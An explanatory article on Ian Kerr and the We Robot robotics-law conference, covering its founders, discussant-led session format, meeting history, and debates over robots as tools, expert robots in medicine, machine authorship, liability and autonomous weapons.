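# Ian Kerr and the We Robot conference on robotics law and policy

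## Who Ian Kerr was and how We Robot began

Ian Kerr (1965–2019) was a Canadian law professor and philosopher who studied what happens when people pass tasks and decisions to machines. With two American law professors, Michael Froomkin and Ryan Calo, he started We Robot, a conference series that has brought lawyers, engineers and philosophers together since 2012 to debate the law and policy of robots. Their subject is robot law, the study of how law applies, or should change to apply, to robots and other automated systems. *Robot Law* (2016), a book the three edited together, covers liability, warfare, policing and personhood. A typical question is who is legally responsible when a police robot mistakes a teenager for a fugitive and shoots them.

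### Kerr's route to robots

Kerr came to the subject through contract law. In 1990 he was in his first year of law school and finishing a doctorate in the philosophy of law. Around the end of the decade, the Uniform Law Conference of Canada, which drafts model statutes for Canadian governments, commissioned him to determine whether computers can enter into contracts. "The question seemed very strange back then", Kerr later wrote, since a contract is at its core an agreement between people.

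He worked out his position in *Spirits in a Material World* (Kerr, 1999), an article on software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user without supervision. The article considered programs that could negotiate and close a deal without any human trader reviewing it or even knowing of it. Such a deal runs into three rules of contract law: only legal persons can make contracts, the parties must have the capacity to do so, and there must be a meeting of minds. A program is not a legal person and forms no intention to be bound. Yet automation would be of little use to businesses unless they knew that courts would enforce the deals their computers made.

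Kerr rejected the proposal to declare such programs legal persons. He also examined the draft statutes of the time, which treated a program as an extension of whoever used it. His own proposal drew on the law of agency, the rules on when one person's dealings bind another.

Kerr's own website, iankerr.ca, describes him as "among the very first scholars in the world" to consider AI and robotics in law. That is fair, though others were also early. His article cites two 1996 papers on related questions, Allen and Widdison's "Can Computers Make Contracts?" and one by Karnow on liability for artificial intelligence.

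When the article appeared, Kerr was teaching law, philosophy and information studies at the University of Western Ontario. He moved to the University of Ottawa's law faculty in 2000 and took up the Canada Research Chair in Ethics, Law and Technology in 2001, according to the University of Ottawa (2019). He chose the chair's title himself. He eventually held posts at Ottawa in law, medicine, philosophy and information studies at the same time.

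His largest project there, On the Identity Trail, brought together dozens of researchers to study anonymity, privacy and identity in a networked society. Michael Geist, the colleague who had recruited him to Ottawa, described its funding as one of the largest grants that Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council had ever made. The resulting book, *Lessons from the Identity Trail*, included work by cryptographers, engineers, philosophers and lawyers, much the same mix that We Robot would later look for.

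By 2012 Kerr was dividing his research into two themes. One was privacy and surveillance, and the other was "human-machine mergers," which ranged from surgically implanting machine parts in people to handing people's tasks and decisions over to machines.

### Why the founders wanted to start early

Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, had written mainly about internet governance, electronic democracy and privacy. Calo was researching privacy and robotics at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society and is now at the University of Washington.

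In November 2011 Calo, in a post titled *We Robot*, circulated the call for papers for a meeting in Coral Gables, Florida, the following April. The organisers wanted the people who design, build and deploy robots to talk with the people who shape the law around them. They asked for legal scholarship and for reports "from the front lines of robot design and development". The many topics listed included licensing rules for robots on public roads, responsibility for robots whose behaviour emerges in unplanned ways, privacy, military use, and machines that practise law or medicine without a licence. Another topic, the differences between virtual and physical robots, could cover the software agents that Kerr had written about in 1999. The stated aim was to help set a research agenda. io9's *Scholarly conference to deal with the legal status of robots* reported that Miami's law school billed the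 event as one of the first of its kind.

Froomkin justified starting the conference in 2012, when few people had encountered a robot more capable than a vacuum cleaner, by comparing robotics to the early internet. "Robotics today is like the Internet was 25 years ago", he told a reporter for Miami New Times' *We Robot 2012 Conference at UM Plans for Violent Machine Uprising* (2012), with the difference that robots can hurt people directly. He thought engineers in both fields failed to see the trouble their inventions would cause in the real world. He gave the example of a thought-controlled artificial leg that kicks someone because its wearer, annoyed, thinks the person deserves it. Froomkin said the law had no framework for deciding who was to blame.

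The comparison was also about scale. Stanford CIS's *Robot Law, book review* describes the founders' fear that a small wrong decision at the start would wreak havoc once billions of people used the technology, and that lawyers would spend 25 years arguing the same points again. Early on, a designer can still change a product cheaply. Froomkin expected that a design change would remove some problems and that others would need a small change in the law. He also expected some real conflicts between what robots might do and what a society values, but thought an early start would help with those too.

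The difficulty with this plan is that anyone who writes rules before a machine is in use has to guess how people will use it, and the internet's history shows how poor such guesses can be. Froomkin seems to have known this. He told the same reporter that the first meeting would not produce answers because it was "far too early for that". Timing was still an issue in 2015. In net.wars' *A short history of We Robot, 2026 edition* (2026), the journalist Wendy Grossman, who has followed the conference from the beginning, sums up that year's meeting with the question of when in a technology's life regulators should step in.

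### Who founded it

The documents disagree about who founded We Robot. In 2012 the University of Miami School of Law's *Speakers & Authors* listed Froomkin as chair of the programme committee, with Calo and Kerr as members. A later page, the law school's *We Robot*, names Froomkin alone as the founder. In *In Memoriam*, Geist says that Froomkin, Calo, Kerr and Markus Wagner, who had a paper on autonomous weapons in the 2012 programme, launched the first conference. The University of Ottawa's *We Robot 2020 virtual edition* calls Froomkin and Calo "We Robot Co-Creators", but this is weak evidence that Kerr was not a founder, because the page was announcing who would appear at a closing event a year after his death. Ottawa's original programme for the same meeting calls Kerr one of the founders.

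Froomkin is the best source on who founded We Robot. The day after Kerr died, Froomkin wrote in *Ian Kerr 1965-2019* (2019) that "the three of us founded We Robot", meaning himself, Calo and Kerr. Tributes to friends can be generous, but Froomkin was sharing credit that his own law school gives to him alone, and Grossman independently names the same three. We Robot therefore had three founders, and Froomkin chaired the first meeting and brought it to his own school. Geist may have been thinking of Wagner's help with that meeting.

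### How a session works

At most academic conferences the author stands up and summarises a paper that few people in the room have read. We Robot dropped that part. The 2011 call set out the following procedure:

1. The author submits the full paper ahead of time, and the organisers post it online. For the first meeting the deadline was 2 April 2012, nineteen days before the opening.
2. Everyone who plans to attend reads it.
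3. At the session a discussant, who is someone other than the author, presents the paper and criticises it, for no more than 10 minutes.
4. The author replies, for no more than 5 minutes.
5. The room discusses the paper for the rest of the time, with the discussant as moderator.

In 2012, a session on a single paper lasted 75 minutes. If the discussant and author kept to their time limits, the audience had an hour. According to the University of Miami School of Law's *Video Archive of We Robot 2012*, most presentations did begin with the discussant, followed by the authors' reply.

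That hour is the purpose of the arrangement. The University of Ottawa wrote on its programme page for the 2020 meeting that the conversation between disciplines is "at the heart of the action" and that attendees are as much a part of the event as the people on stage. The format probably also helps a mixed audience, because a discussant from another field has to restate the argument in words an outsider would use. The author finds out at once what a careful reader took the paper to mean. In 2012, the philosopher Samir Chopra introduced a paper on injury liability by the tort scholar F. Patrick Hubbard. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who had also worked as a robotics engineer, introduced one on machine agency by the computer scientist Josh Storrs Hall.

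The method depends on people reading the papers, and an author whose discussant misunderstood the paper has only five minutes to correct the misreading.

The call also invited engineers to present their own works in progress. These talks could be purely descriptive, without a legal argument. A later call from Stanford Law School stated a preference for proposals that legal scholars and technologists had collaborated on.

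### The first meeting, April 2012

The first We Robot conference took place at the University of Miami School of Law on 21 and 22 April 2012, under the title "Setting the Agenda". The programme in the school's *We Robot 2012* lists twelve papers and three project presentations.

Neil Richards, a privacy lawyer, and William Smart, a roboticist, opened the first day with "How Should the Law Think About Robots?". A group that included four teachers from the US Military Academy at West Point followed with a paper on automated law enforcement, and Hubbard presented his paper on liability after lunch. Between the papers, the general counsel of Liquid Robotics gave a company presentation. Calo moderated the final panel of the day, on social issues. Kate Darling of the MIT Media Lab proposed extending legal rights to social robots, Sinziana Gutiu wrote about sex robots and consent, and Kristen Thomasen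 asked whether robot-assisted interrogation would be constitutional.

Kerr had two papers on the second day. The first, written with Jason Millar, a doctoral student in philosophy, was about when people should give way to machines that outperform human experts. Froomkin was the discussant. Later that afternoon, a panel on military robotics included a paper by Kerr and Katie Szilagyi on how lethal autonomous robots might stretch the idea of military necessity, the principle that permits force needed for a legitimate military aim. The panel's other three papers were by Wagner, the international lawyer Oren Gross, and Richard O'Meara, a retired brigadier general.

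Gutiu, Thomasen and Szilagyi were still law students at Ottawa. Between them, Kerr and these three students contributed to four of the twelve papers, a large share for one law school at a conference it wasn't hosting. So Kerr did more to help start We Robot than serve on the committee.

The meeting had no guarantee of a successor. Over lunch on the Sunday, Froomkin led an open discussion on "The Future of We Robot".

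### Later meetings

Miami hosted five of the first twelve meetings, and other North American universities took the rest.

| Year | Host | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | University of Miami | 21–22 April |
| 2013 | Stanford | April |
| 2014 | University of Miami | 4–5 April |
| 2015 | University of Washington, Seattle | 10–11 April |
| 2016 | University of Miami | 1–2 April |
| 2017 | Yale | 31 March–1 April |
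| 2018 | Stanford | 12–14 April |
| 2019 | University of Miami | 12–13 April |
| 2020 | University of Ottawa | 22–25 September, online |
| 2021 | University of Miami | 23–25 September |
| 2022 | University of Washington, Seattle | September |
| 2023 | Boston University | September |
| 2024 | No meeting | |
| 2025 | University of Windsor, Ontario | 3–5 April |
| 2026 | Robotics and AI Law Society, Berlin | 23–25 April |
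| 2027 | University of Oxford (planned) | 22–24 April |

We Robot was due to meet in person in Ottawa on 2–4 April 2020, after an evening in Kerr's memory. The pandemic prevented that, so the organisers recorded the exchanges between discussants and authors over the summer and released them online in September. Canada first hosted the conference in person in 2025, when Thomasen, by then a professor at Windsor, chaired the meeting described in Windsor Law's *We Robot 2025*. Discussants still opened the sessions, and the organisers closed the meeting by awarding a paper prize in Kerr's name.

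Grossman writes that there was no conference in 2024 because the organisers skipped that year to return to their old April slot, although Miami's list of past conferences has "We Robot Europe" for 2024. The European hosts' own pages support her. *We Robot will come to Berlin*, from the Robotics and AI Law Society (RAILS), describes the 2026 meeting as the conference's expansion to Europe. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *We Robot 2027* counts the Oxford meeting as the fifteenth, which is correct only if there was no meeting in 2024.

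## Should the law treat robots as tools or as something more?

In "How Should the Law Think About Robots?", the first paper at the first We Robot, Neil Richards and William Smart argued that robots are tools, and that lawmakers should look at what a robot does and ignore what it resembles. Calo, Darling and Kerr all thought this left something out. None of the three claimed that existing robots had minds, so the disagreement is narrower than it sounds.

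### The android fallacy

Richards and Smart, who call robots tools, defined a robot as a constructed system that displays physical and mental agency but is not biologically alive. They used "mental agency" to mean behaviour that looks like choice, and they wanted lawmakers to remember what causes it. In a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *How Should the Law Think About Robots?*, they wrote that the same inputs always give the same outputs, but that a robot "will never see exactly the same input twice". Open Rights Group's *A really fancy hammer with a gun* gives Smart's explanation that a half-degree change in temperature or a slight change in the light, which a person would miss, is a new situation for a robot's sensors. Onlookers who see the robot behave differently in what seems to be the same situation credit it with a will of its own.

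Richards and Smart use the term "android fallacy" for judging a robot in law by its human-like form instead of its function. In a review of *Robot Law*, Nuno Sousa e Silva (2016) retells their example of a driverless car that comes in two versions. One has a built-in control system that is out of sight, and the other has an android chauffeur at the wheel. If both versions have the same sensors and software and hit a pedestrian in the same way, a court that looked at function would treat the manufacturer identically in the two cases. A court swayed by the android's appearance might feel that the chauffeur had made a mistake, as human drivers do, and treat the manufacturer more leniently. Manufacturers could then lower their legal risk by making their robots look human.

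This is the best argument for calling robots tools. Herbert Burkert, reviewing the paper for Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars recommend each other's work, similarly warned that the more human a robot seems, the more responsibility shifts away from its designers. There is some evidence that people think this way. Calo cites a Stanford experiment in which people who worked through a robot gave it more of the blame for failure and more of the praise for success when it looked more human.

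Richards and Smart also had a historical reason to worry that a bad first metaphor for robots could last for decades. In 1928 the US Supreme Court held that wiretapping was not a search, because the police had not physically entered the suspects' property. The court did not abandon that view of searches until 1967.

Their point about determinism is weaker. A Slashdot reader replaced "robot" with "person" in the passage about inputs and outputs, and it made just as much sense. If human behaviour also follows from its causes, determinism can't separate people from tools. Samir Chopra, in his post *We Robot 2012 – Day One*, called the suggestion that robots are "just tools" bizarre and doubted that warnings about the android fallacy were much use. The objection to determinism doesn't affect the car example, though, because that example depends only on the two cars doing the same thing.

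### Calo's three features

In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, Calo (2015) described robots as artificial systems that sense, process and act upon the world. He argued that they combine three features that will force lawyers to rethink existing rules.

The first, which Calo called embodiment, is that a robot runs on software but can physically hurt someone. This matters because American courts and Congress had spent decades protecting the software business from lawsuits. Courts limited claims for purely economic loss, so nobody expects to sue Microsoft when Word freezes and destroys a manuscript. Congress protected websites from liability for what their users post. These compromises made sense when only information was at stake, but Calo expected them to stop working once the same kind of code could injure people.

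Emergence is useful behaviour that nobody specifically programmed or predicted. Calo preferred the word to "autonomy", which suggests that the robot decides to act, and he thought little was gained by pretending that robots have intentions. Emergence creates a legal problem because negligence law depends on what a defendant could have foreseen and criminal law on what a defendant intended or knew. If a delivery robot injures someone in a way its owner could not have expected, there may be nobody to hold at fault.

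Calo illustrated the problem with a famous English case in which a barrel fell out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by. The victim did not need to prove exactly what the warehouse owner did wrong, because barrels don't normally fall out of windows unless someone has been careless. But a victim can use this shortcut only against a defendant who had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. If several robots help to diagnose and treat a hospital patient, control may be divided among a manufacturer, several programmers and the hospital, or perhaps nobody has it.

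The third feature is social valence, which means that people tend to respond to robots as though they were social beings. One soldier in Iraq ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a damaged robot. American tort law generally does not compensate people for injuries they suffer while rescuing their possessions, even pets. Calo asked whether that rule is fair when attachment to a machine is deep and predictable. He concluded that the law may need a new category "halfway between person and object".

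Richards and Smart warn lawmakers against the human habit of treating robots like people, while Calo wants lawmakers to plan for it. They can both be right, because a judge can refuse to treat an android chauffeur as a driver and still accept that a company should have foreseen that customers would take risks for a robot with a face.

In *The Path of Robotics Law*, Jack Balkin (2015) praised Calo's account but objected to the idea that a technology has "essential qualities". Balkin, who teaches constitutional law at Yale, said that in 1991 people might have picked anonymity and the ability to ignore borders as essential to the internet. By 1999 it was clear that states could control a good deal of internet traffic and that users were less anonymous than they had seemed. He argued that embodiment stands out to lawyers mainly because earlier courts chose to limit liability for economic losses,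 even though a trading program can destabilise a securities market without touching anyone.

Balkin wanted lawyers to ask how to divide rights and duties among people when a machine causes harm or creates something valuable. He replaced social valence with the "substitution effect," in which people let a machine stand in for a person or an animal, but only for some purposes, and drop the comparison when it stops suiting them. He predicted that owners would take credit for the good their machines did and blame the machines' unpredictability for the damage. The substitution effect is more useful than Calo's "halfway" category because a judge can use it to examine who gains from the description.

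### Protecting robots that feel nothing

Darling's paper, "Extending Legal Rights to Social Robots", went furthest from the tool view. Social robots are machines that interact with people on an emotional level, and Darling thought that some of the reasons for protecting animals might also apply to these robots, though she didn't claim that they could suffer. According to Sousa e Silva's summary, her reasons were about people: laws against abusing robots would discourage violence in general and spare others, especially children, from seeing the abuse, and abusing a robot may be a sign of a violent personality.

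The last reason has some support from research on animals. Calo notes that the link between cruelty to animals and cruelty to people is strong enough that some places require officers who investigate animal abuse to call child welfare services if children live in the house. But someone who kicks a robot usually knows that, unlike a dog, it feels no pain. Calo treated a similar link for robots as something still to study, so the case for legislation was weak.

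Darling would protect robots based on how they look and behave towards people. This resembles the android fallacy, but a social robot is designed to win affection, so its form is part of its function. Balkin's approach also makes Darling's proposal less strange, because lawmakers can use a legal fiction to protect robots for the sake of the people around them. What Darling calls a right for robots would then be a duty that people owe to one another.

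### Kerr and the expert robot

Kerr rejected the word "tool", at least for the most capable machines. In *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*, the book version of their 2012 paper, Millar and Kerr used the example of IBM's Watson, the question-answering system that beat the two best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. They wrote that Richards and Smart would call Watson "a really smart toaster".

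A factory robot that paints cars repeats programmed movements, so a surprise means that something has gone wrong. Watson's designers wanted it to produce unexpected answers. They couldn't predict these even by reading every line of its code, because the system drew on a huge and changing body of information and adjusted itself as it learned. Millar and Kerr wrote that the code "underdetermines" the behaviour.

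They then compared Watson with human experts, using the work of the sociologist Harry Collins. Collins had observed that scientists who try to repeat an experiment from the published instructions often fail, and succeed only after working alongside someone who has done it. The missing ingredient is tacit knowledge, meaning things people know how to do without being able to state the rules. The argument runs as follows:

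1. Written rules do not fully account for what a human expert does. Tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and mentoring, fills the gap.
2. Watson's code does not fully account for its success either.
3. Watson also receives a kind of mentoring, since human experts mark its answers as right or wrong and its learning algorithms adjust.
4. So Watson has tacit knowledge in a weak sense, and it makes sense to call such a machine an expert.

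Millar and Kerr used "weak" carefully and did not claim that Watson understood anything or had desires. Even so, the second step of their argument proves less than they needed. Watson's code, its data and everything it has learned may completely determine its answers, as Richards and Smart would say, even if no human can predict them. Unpredictability alone is also a poor sign of expertise, since the weather is unpredictable and has no expertise.

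Millar and Kerr count a robot as an expert when strong evidence shows that it can consistently perform a well-defined set of tasks, of a kind people associate with human expertise, with better results on average than the average human expert. Because this test measures only results, a perfectly predictable machine could pass it, although they said they would be inclined to call such a machine a sophisticated tool. They therefore had two ideas of an expert robot, and the one based on results is much easier to defend.

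Millar and Kerr also considered the objection that real experts can explain their decisions. A patient expects a doctor to say why she recommends an operation. They replied that explanations are examples of expertise, not tests of it, and that doctors are experts because they have trained for years, make good decisions and belong to a community of other doctors. Watson could also give a limited explanation of its answers. On television it displayed its three best answers with its confidence in each.

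The reply is only partly convincing. A confidence score shows a patient the level of confidence assigned to an answer but gives no medical reason for it. Watson also lacked membership in a community of experts. Collins and his colleague Robert Evans had required newcomers to prove themselves in conversation with existing experts, and Millar and Kerr had to drop that condition to count Watson as an expert.

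Kerr and Smart took up the subject again at the 2016 conference. A speaker page for We Robot (2017) lists Kerr, one of the chief critics of the tool view, as the discussant for "What do We Really Know About Robots and the Law?", a paper by Smart, who helped originate that view. As discussant, Kerr had to present Smart's paper.

### Machine judges and machine authors

Kerr did not think that good results could qualify a machine for every role. In *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot* (2014), he and Carissima Mathen, a constitutional scholar at Ottawa, imagined that the head of the US Supreme Court turns out to be a machine, and asked whether it could really be a judge. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had distinguished between behaving in line with a rule and accepting it as a reason to act and to criticise others. A machine might give every ruling that a good judge would without accepting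 any rule in Hart's sense, so sound rulings alone do not settle the question.

*The Death of the AI Author*, which Kerr wrote with the copyright scholar Carys Craig and which first circulated in 2019, is more absolute. Craig and Kerr argued that AI authorship is a category mistake that no improvement in the machines could fix. They saw authorship as communication between people, meant to build relationships and a sense of self, so in their view even a program that produced a flawless novel would not be an author.

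The claim that Watson may be an expert is mostly consistent with the claim that no machine can be an author. A diagnosis is right or wrong whoever makes it, so a record of results can show that a machine is good at diagnosis, but no such record could show that it is communicating with anyone. Kerr's position is still awkward, because he dropped the community requirement for experts and then relied on something close to it for authors. Medicine is partly a relationship too, and a patient may want a doctor who understands what it is to be ill. The expert-robot argument therefore works best for narrow tasks such as reading a scan, and much less well for a doctor's whole job.

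American courts have since reached Craig and Kerr's conclusion about authors on different grounds. Annemarie Bridy, listed in the University of Miami School of Law programme as the discussant for Richards and Smart's paper, wrote in 2012 that US law could not give copyright to a program, because a program is not a legal person. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested this by naming a system he called the Creativity Machine as the sole author of a picture. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (March 2025), a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him. The judges relied on the wording of the Copyright Act, which ties copyright to things like an author's lifespan, heirs and signature, and read the Act as treating machines as tools.

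Thaler had also argued that the picture was a "work made for hire", a rule that treats an employer as the author of an employee's work. Balkin had suggested in 2015 that courts might apply this rule to art made by AI. The court rejected Thaler's argument. It did not decide whether Thaler himself was the author through his use of the machine, because he had raised that argument too late. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on people who use AI in their own creative work.

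### Does the label change who pays?

Whether the law treats robots as tools matters because comparing a person to a robot has affected whom a court blamed. In Popular Science's *The Secret History Of American Robot Law*, Calo describes *Frye v. Baskin*, a traffic case from around 1950. The court treated one person as the robot of another, in effect as a tool, and so found that person not to blame.

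Some lawyers would make the machine itself liable. Quartz's *The case for considering robots people* describes an example from the lawyer John Frank Weaver, in which a driverless car swerves to avoid a deer and hits another car. Weaver thinks that if a good human driver would have done the same, the robot should be liable and the manufacturer should not pay. But a car has no money, and Oxford Law Blogs' *Robots’ Legal Personality* (2017) notes that a liable car might also need the power to own property and make contracts. Some person or company would have to supply that property, so the law would still have to decide who pays. Twelve years after the first We Robot, the book chapter *I, Robot?* (2024) still discussed legal personality for robots in terms of the android fallacy.

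Millar and Kerr argued that product liability suits a tool that fails because of a defect, but a machine like Watson can give a harmful answer without being defective in the usual sense. They suggested treating a hospital that relied on such a machine somewhat as if one of its doctors had made the decision, and did not ask for robots themselves to pay damages. A court would then ask whether the decision met the standard of care, the level of skill and caution that negligence law requires. Nobody knows what that standard is for a robot, and it may be impossible to explain the machine's reasoning to the judge.

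So the label can change the outcome even when every possible defendant is human. If courts treat Watson as a product, a patient injured by a defect can often sue the seller without proving that anyone was careless. If they treat it more like an expert, the patient may have to show that the decision fell below a standard that doesn't yet exist. That would leave the patient worse off, which is a good reason for courts to be slow to stop calling Watson a tool, even if Kerr was right that the word describes it badly.

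California has dealt with part of the problem without deciding whether an AI system is a tool or something more. Under AB 316, a state law in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Balkin expected people to make this excuse. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, so Calo's problem of emergence remains.

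The question is harder in criminal law. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a car for an illegal U-turn and found nobody in the driver's seat. James Mixon (2026), in *No box for robot*, explains that such violations now go to the manufacturer's regulator. Mixon, a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, thinks this arrangement works until a driverless car kills someone, because homicide requires a guilty mind. Treating the car as an expert rather than a tool would not give it one, and a prosecutor would still have to find a person who had been reckless or worse.

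## When should people hand decisions to machines?

Kerr's answer depended on the setting. In medicine, he and Millar argued that people should usually defer to a machine with a better record than human experts. But he campaigned for a ban on machines that decide whom to kill in war.

### The case for following the robot

Millar and Kerr started from evidence-based practice, the principle that an expert should do whatever the best available evidence favours. A pharmacist recommends acetaminophen for a high fever because it works better than the alternatives, and nobody asks for a further reason. They called this the "normative pull" of evidence and applied it to expert robots:

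1. If the evidence shows that one option is the most likely to turn out well, an expert ought to take it.
2. An expert robot, by definition, gets better results at its task than the average human expert.
3. So when the robot and a human expert disagree, the evidence favours the robot.
4. A human who overrules the robot and proves right has had moral luck. The outcome was good, but nothing known at the time justified the choice.

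The argument is about urgent decisions, such as those in an emergency room or a car in heavy traffic. With more time, people can compare the robot's reasons with the human's. In an emergency, a doctor may have time to disagree with the machine but not to work out whose reasons are better.

One objection is that a doctor can sometimes see that the machine has made an obvious mistake, as Watson did on *Jeopardy!* when it placed Toronto in the United States. Millar and Kerr accepted that, to catch such errors, hospitals might at first need a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in the machine's decision or can overrule it. But in most disagreements between experts, each side thinks the evidence is clearly in its favor, so a rule that let doctors overrule the machine when it was "clearly" wrong would let them do so whenever they felt sure.

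The first step in Millar and Kerr's argument is open to doubt. The definition of evidence-based medicine they quote combines research evidence with the individual doctor's expertise, so it already includes the doctor's judgement. The robot's record is also an average over many patients, and the doctor may have information about a particular patient that the robot lacks. Millar and Kerr do add the condition "ceteris paribus", or other things being equal, but other things are often not equal in a hospital.

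Neither presented the conclusion as simply good news. They opened with a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who predicted that people would hand machines more and more decisions, because machines made better ones, until people could no longer take those decisions back. One of them (they didn't say which) was "deeply sympathetic" to trusting human intuition instead.

Millar and Kerr also found that, paradoxically, the evidence that justifies relying on a robot can leave a court without a standard for judging its decision. When a doctor's decision harms a patient, other doctors can explain to the judge how and why she made it. A hospital that followed a robot may have only the robot's track record to offer, which shows why the hospital trusted the robot in general but not why the robot chose this diagnosis for this patient. A legal duty to build robots that can explain their decisions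 would help, but Millar and Kerr worried that it might keep useful machines out of hospitals.

### Nine out of ten against seven

Millar and Kerr imagined a robot that is right nine times out of ten and a human who is right seven times out of ten. To illustrate, if a robot and a doctor had those success rates across 100 urgent cases, the robot would be right in about 90 and the doctor in about 70. If their errors were independent, the cases the robot got wrong would be no harder than usual for the doctor, who would get about seven of those ten right.

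| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot right** | 63 | 27 |
| **Robot wrong** | 7 | 3 |

In 100 cases, a hospital would make 70 correct decisions by always following the doctor and 90 by always following the robot. But the doctor is right in 7 of the 10 cases that the robot gets wrong. If the hospital could reliably identify those 7, it would make 97 correct decisions by following the doctor in them and the robot in the rest.

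A doctor's method for deciding when to overrule the robot would not have to be perfect. A doctor who overruled it in 5 of the 7 cases where only the doctor was right, and in 4 of the 27 where only the robot was right, would get 91 cases right overall. Tossing a coin at every disagreement would get about 80 right. Feeling confident is not enough reason to overrule the robot, because when only one of them is right, it is the robot almost four times out of five.

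Without the assumption that the doctor's and the robot's errors are independent, the gap of 20 stays the same, but the 7 could disappear. If the doctor struggles with the same difficult patients as the robot, there is nothing to gain from overruling it.

Whether a successful override is only luck depends on whether anyone can pick out the 7 beforehand. Millar and Kerr thought there was no systematic way to do this, but some recent research suggests that there sometimes is. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which hospital prediction models missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. Such models do badly with unusual patients, such as those with abnormal vital signs. A model that poor would not count as an expert robot, but a machine with an excellent average could have a similar weakness, and a doctor can see an abnormal vital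 sign before she knows the outcome. Berz adds that researchers still have no robust way to predict when these models will fail.

### When the law pushes doctors aside

Kerr himself helped write the best counter to the 2012 argument, *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019), which drew on comments from We Robot 2018. He and his co-authors, Froomkin and the McGill University computer scientist Joelle Pineau, accepted that machines would overtake doctors at diagnosis in at least some specialties. They asked how American malpractice law would respond and what would follow over the years.

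They expected the law to require hospitals to use diagnostic machines. Once a machine was demonstrably better than doctors, a hospital that relied on doctors alone would fall below the standard of care, and injured patients could sue. A doctor who overruled the machine would take "a terrible malpractice risk". Hospitals would then need fewer diagnosticians, so fewer people would train in diagnosis and the skill would decline. Critics already blamed surgical robots for a loss of skill among trainee surgeons.

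The machines could also become less accurate, because they learn from cases that people have diagnosed. If nearly all new records contain machine diagnoses, a machine's consistent mistakes will fill the records too, with no competing diagnoses to expose them. Froomkin and colleagues called this a "diagnostic monoculture". The problem would be worse if machines also chose the treatment, because patients with the same symptoms would all receive the same care and nobody would find out that something else worked better.

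The 2012 and 2019 arguments are compatible, because following the robot may be the right choice for each patient today and still do damage if every hospital does it for twenty years.

Froomkin and colleagues considered several remedies, including a tax on machine diagnosis and a control group. They preferred changing the standard of care to require meaningful participation by a physician. They admitted this would be expensive, since hospitals would pay for both the machine and the doctors. They also saw that the public's interest in keeping human judgement could conflict with a patient's interest in the best available diagnosis. In the worked example, a doctor who always preferred her own opinion would deprive 20 patients in 100 of a correct diagnosis.

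But doctors can stay in practice without making the final decision. They could diagnose a share of cases independently, and the hospital could record their answers while acting on the machine's in emergencies. That would preserve their skills and provide new data at less risk to patients. It would also be fairer to them, since they might otherwise become what Madeleine Clare Elish calls moral crumple zones, people who take the blame for systems they barely control.

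### Recent evidence and a reply from English law

Froomkin and colleagues predicted that a doctor and a machine together would at first do better than either alone, because they make different mistakes, and that this advantage would shrink as machines improved. A 2025 study by Nikolas Zöller and colleagues, which Berz summarises, supports the first part of the prediction. The researchers analysed more than 40,000 diagnoses of 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups of AI systems were more accurate than 85% of the doctors, and groups that mixed people and AI were even more accurate.

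This is evidence that the 7 cases exist and that hospitals could capture some of them. It is weaker evidence for letting a single doctor overrule a machine in an emergency, because the gain came from combining a group's answers. Written cases also leave out what a doctor might notice at the bedside.

Other results suggest that the advantage could shrink quickly. Microsoft reported in 2025 that its diagnostic system reached up to 85% accuracy on case studies where experienced physicians scored less than a quarter of that. If a machine is right in 85 cases out of 100 and a doctor in 20, and their errors are independent, only the doctor is right in 3 cases and only the machine is right in 68. The doctor would have to be extremely selective for her overrides to help. Doctors can also override too rarely. Berz cites research showing that clinicians who use AI for advice tend to rely on it too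 much and check it less carefully, so a physician who reviews the machine's decisions may not catch its mistakes.

Berz disputes the legal prediction, at least for England. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. Since *Bolitho* (1997), that opinion must also have a logical basis. Berz argues that a machine's better average performance does not by itself oblige a doctor to use it or follow its advice, partly because an average can hide systematic harm to minority groups. In her view, the duty arises only when an institution has validated and endorsed the system and the doctor has enough information to judge whether it suits the patient.

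She also partly answers Millar and Kerr's paradox. If a hospital or developer fails to keep or disclose information it controls, a court may draw conclusions against it. The court can then examine how people chose, tested and documented the machine, without inventing a standard of care for robots.

The disagreement with Froomkin and colleagues is partly about timing. English doctors who depart from established protocols already have to explain themselves, and under *Bolitho* a court can reject medical opinion that is out of date. Once official guidelines recommend a diagnostic machine, overruling it will be legally risky in England as well.

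### Weapons and military necessity

Kerr and Szilagyi (2016) saw a similar temptation to hand decisions to machines in war, and thought it dangerous. The law of war requires armed forces to distinguish combatants from civilians, to keep harm to civilians in proportion to the military advantage, and to use only force that serves a legitimate military aim (the principle of military necessity). *Asleep at the Switch*, their chapter from the 2012 conference, argued that lethal autonomous weapons, machines that could select and kill people without human intervention, would loosen these limits even if nobody rewrote the law.

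Kerr and Szilagyi disputed an assumption regulators often make, that technology is neutral and the same rules therefore work the same way for any weapon. They argued that what seems necessary depends on what is possible. Suppose a commander leaves an enemy-held building alone because he would lose too many soldiers storming it. If he acquires armed robots, he can take the building, and he may come to see taking it as necessary. The same rule now permits more destruction. They therefore described the robots as a "force multiplier" of military necessity. In *Evitable Conflicts, Inevitable Technologies* (2018), they extended the criticism to proportionality and called this effect "normative pull."

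New weapons could also narrow what commanders can justify. If a small robot can disable one gunman, a commander will find it harder to argue that he needed to bomb the whole building. Kerr and Szilagyi make a good case that weapons technology is not neutral, but whether it encourages or limits the use of force depends on the weapon and on how commanders and their lawyers behave.

The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman oppose a ban on autonomous weapons and have argued that these weapons might come to obey the law of war better than soldiers do. *The Problem with Killer Robots* (2020) lists the usual arguments for this view. Robots may be better at telling combatants from civilians. They don't need to protect themselves, so they can take risks to gather more information before firing. They also assess a situation faster than people do, and without fear or anger.

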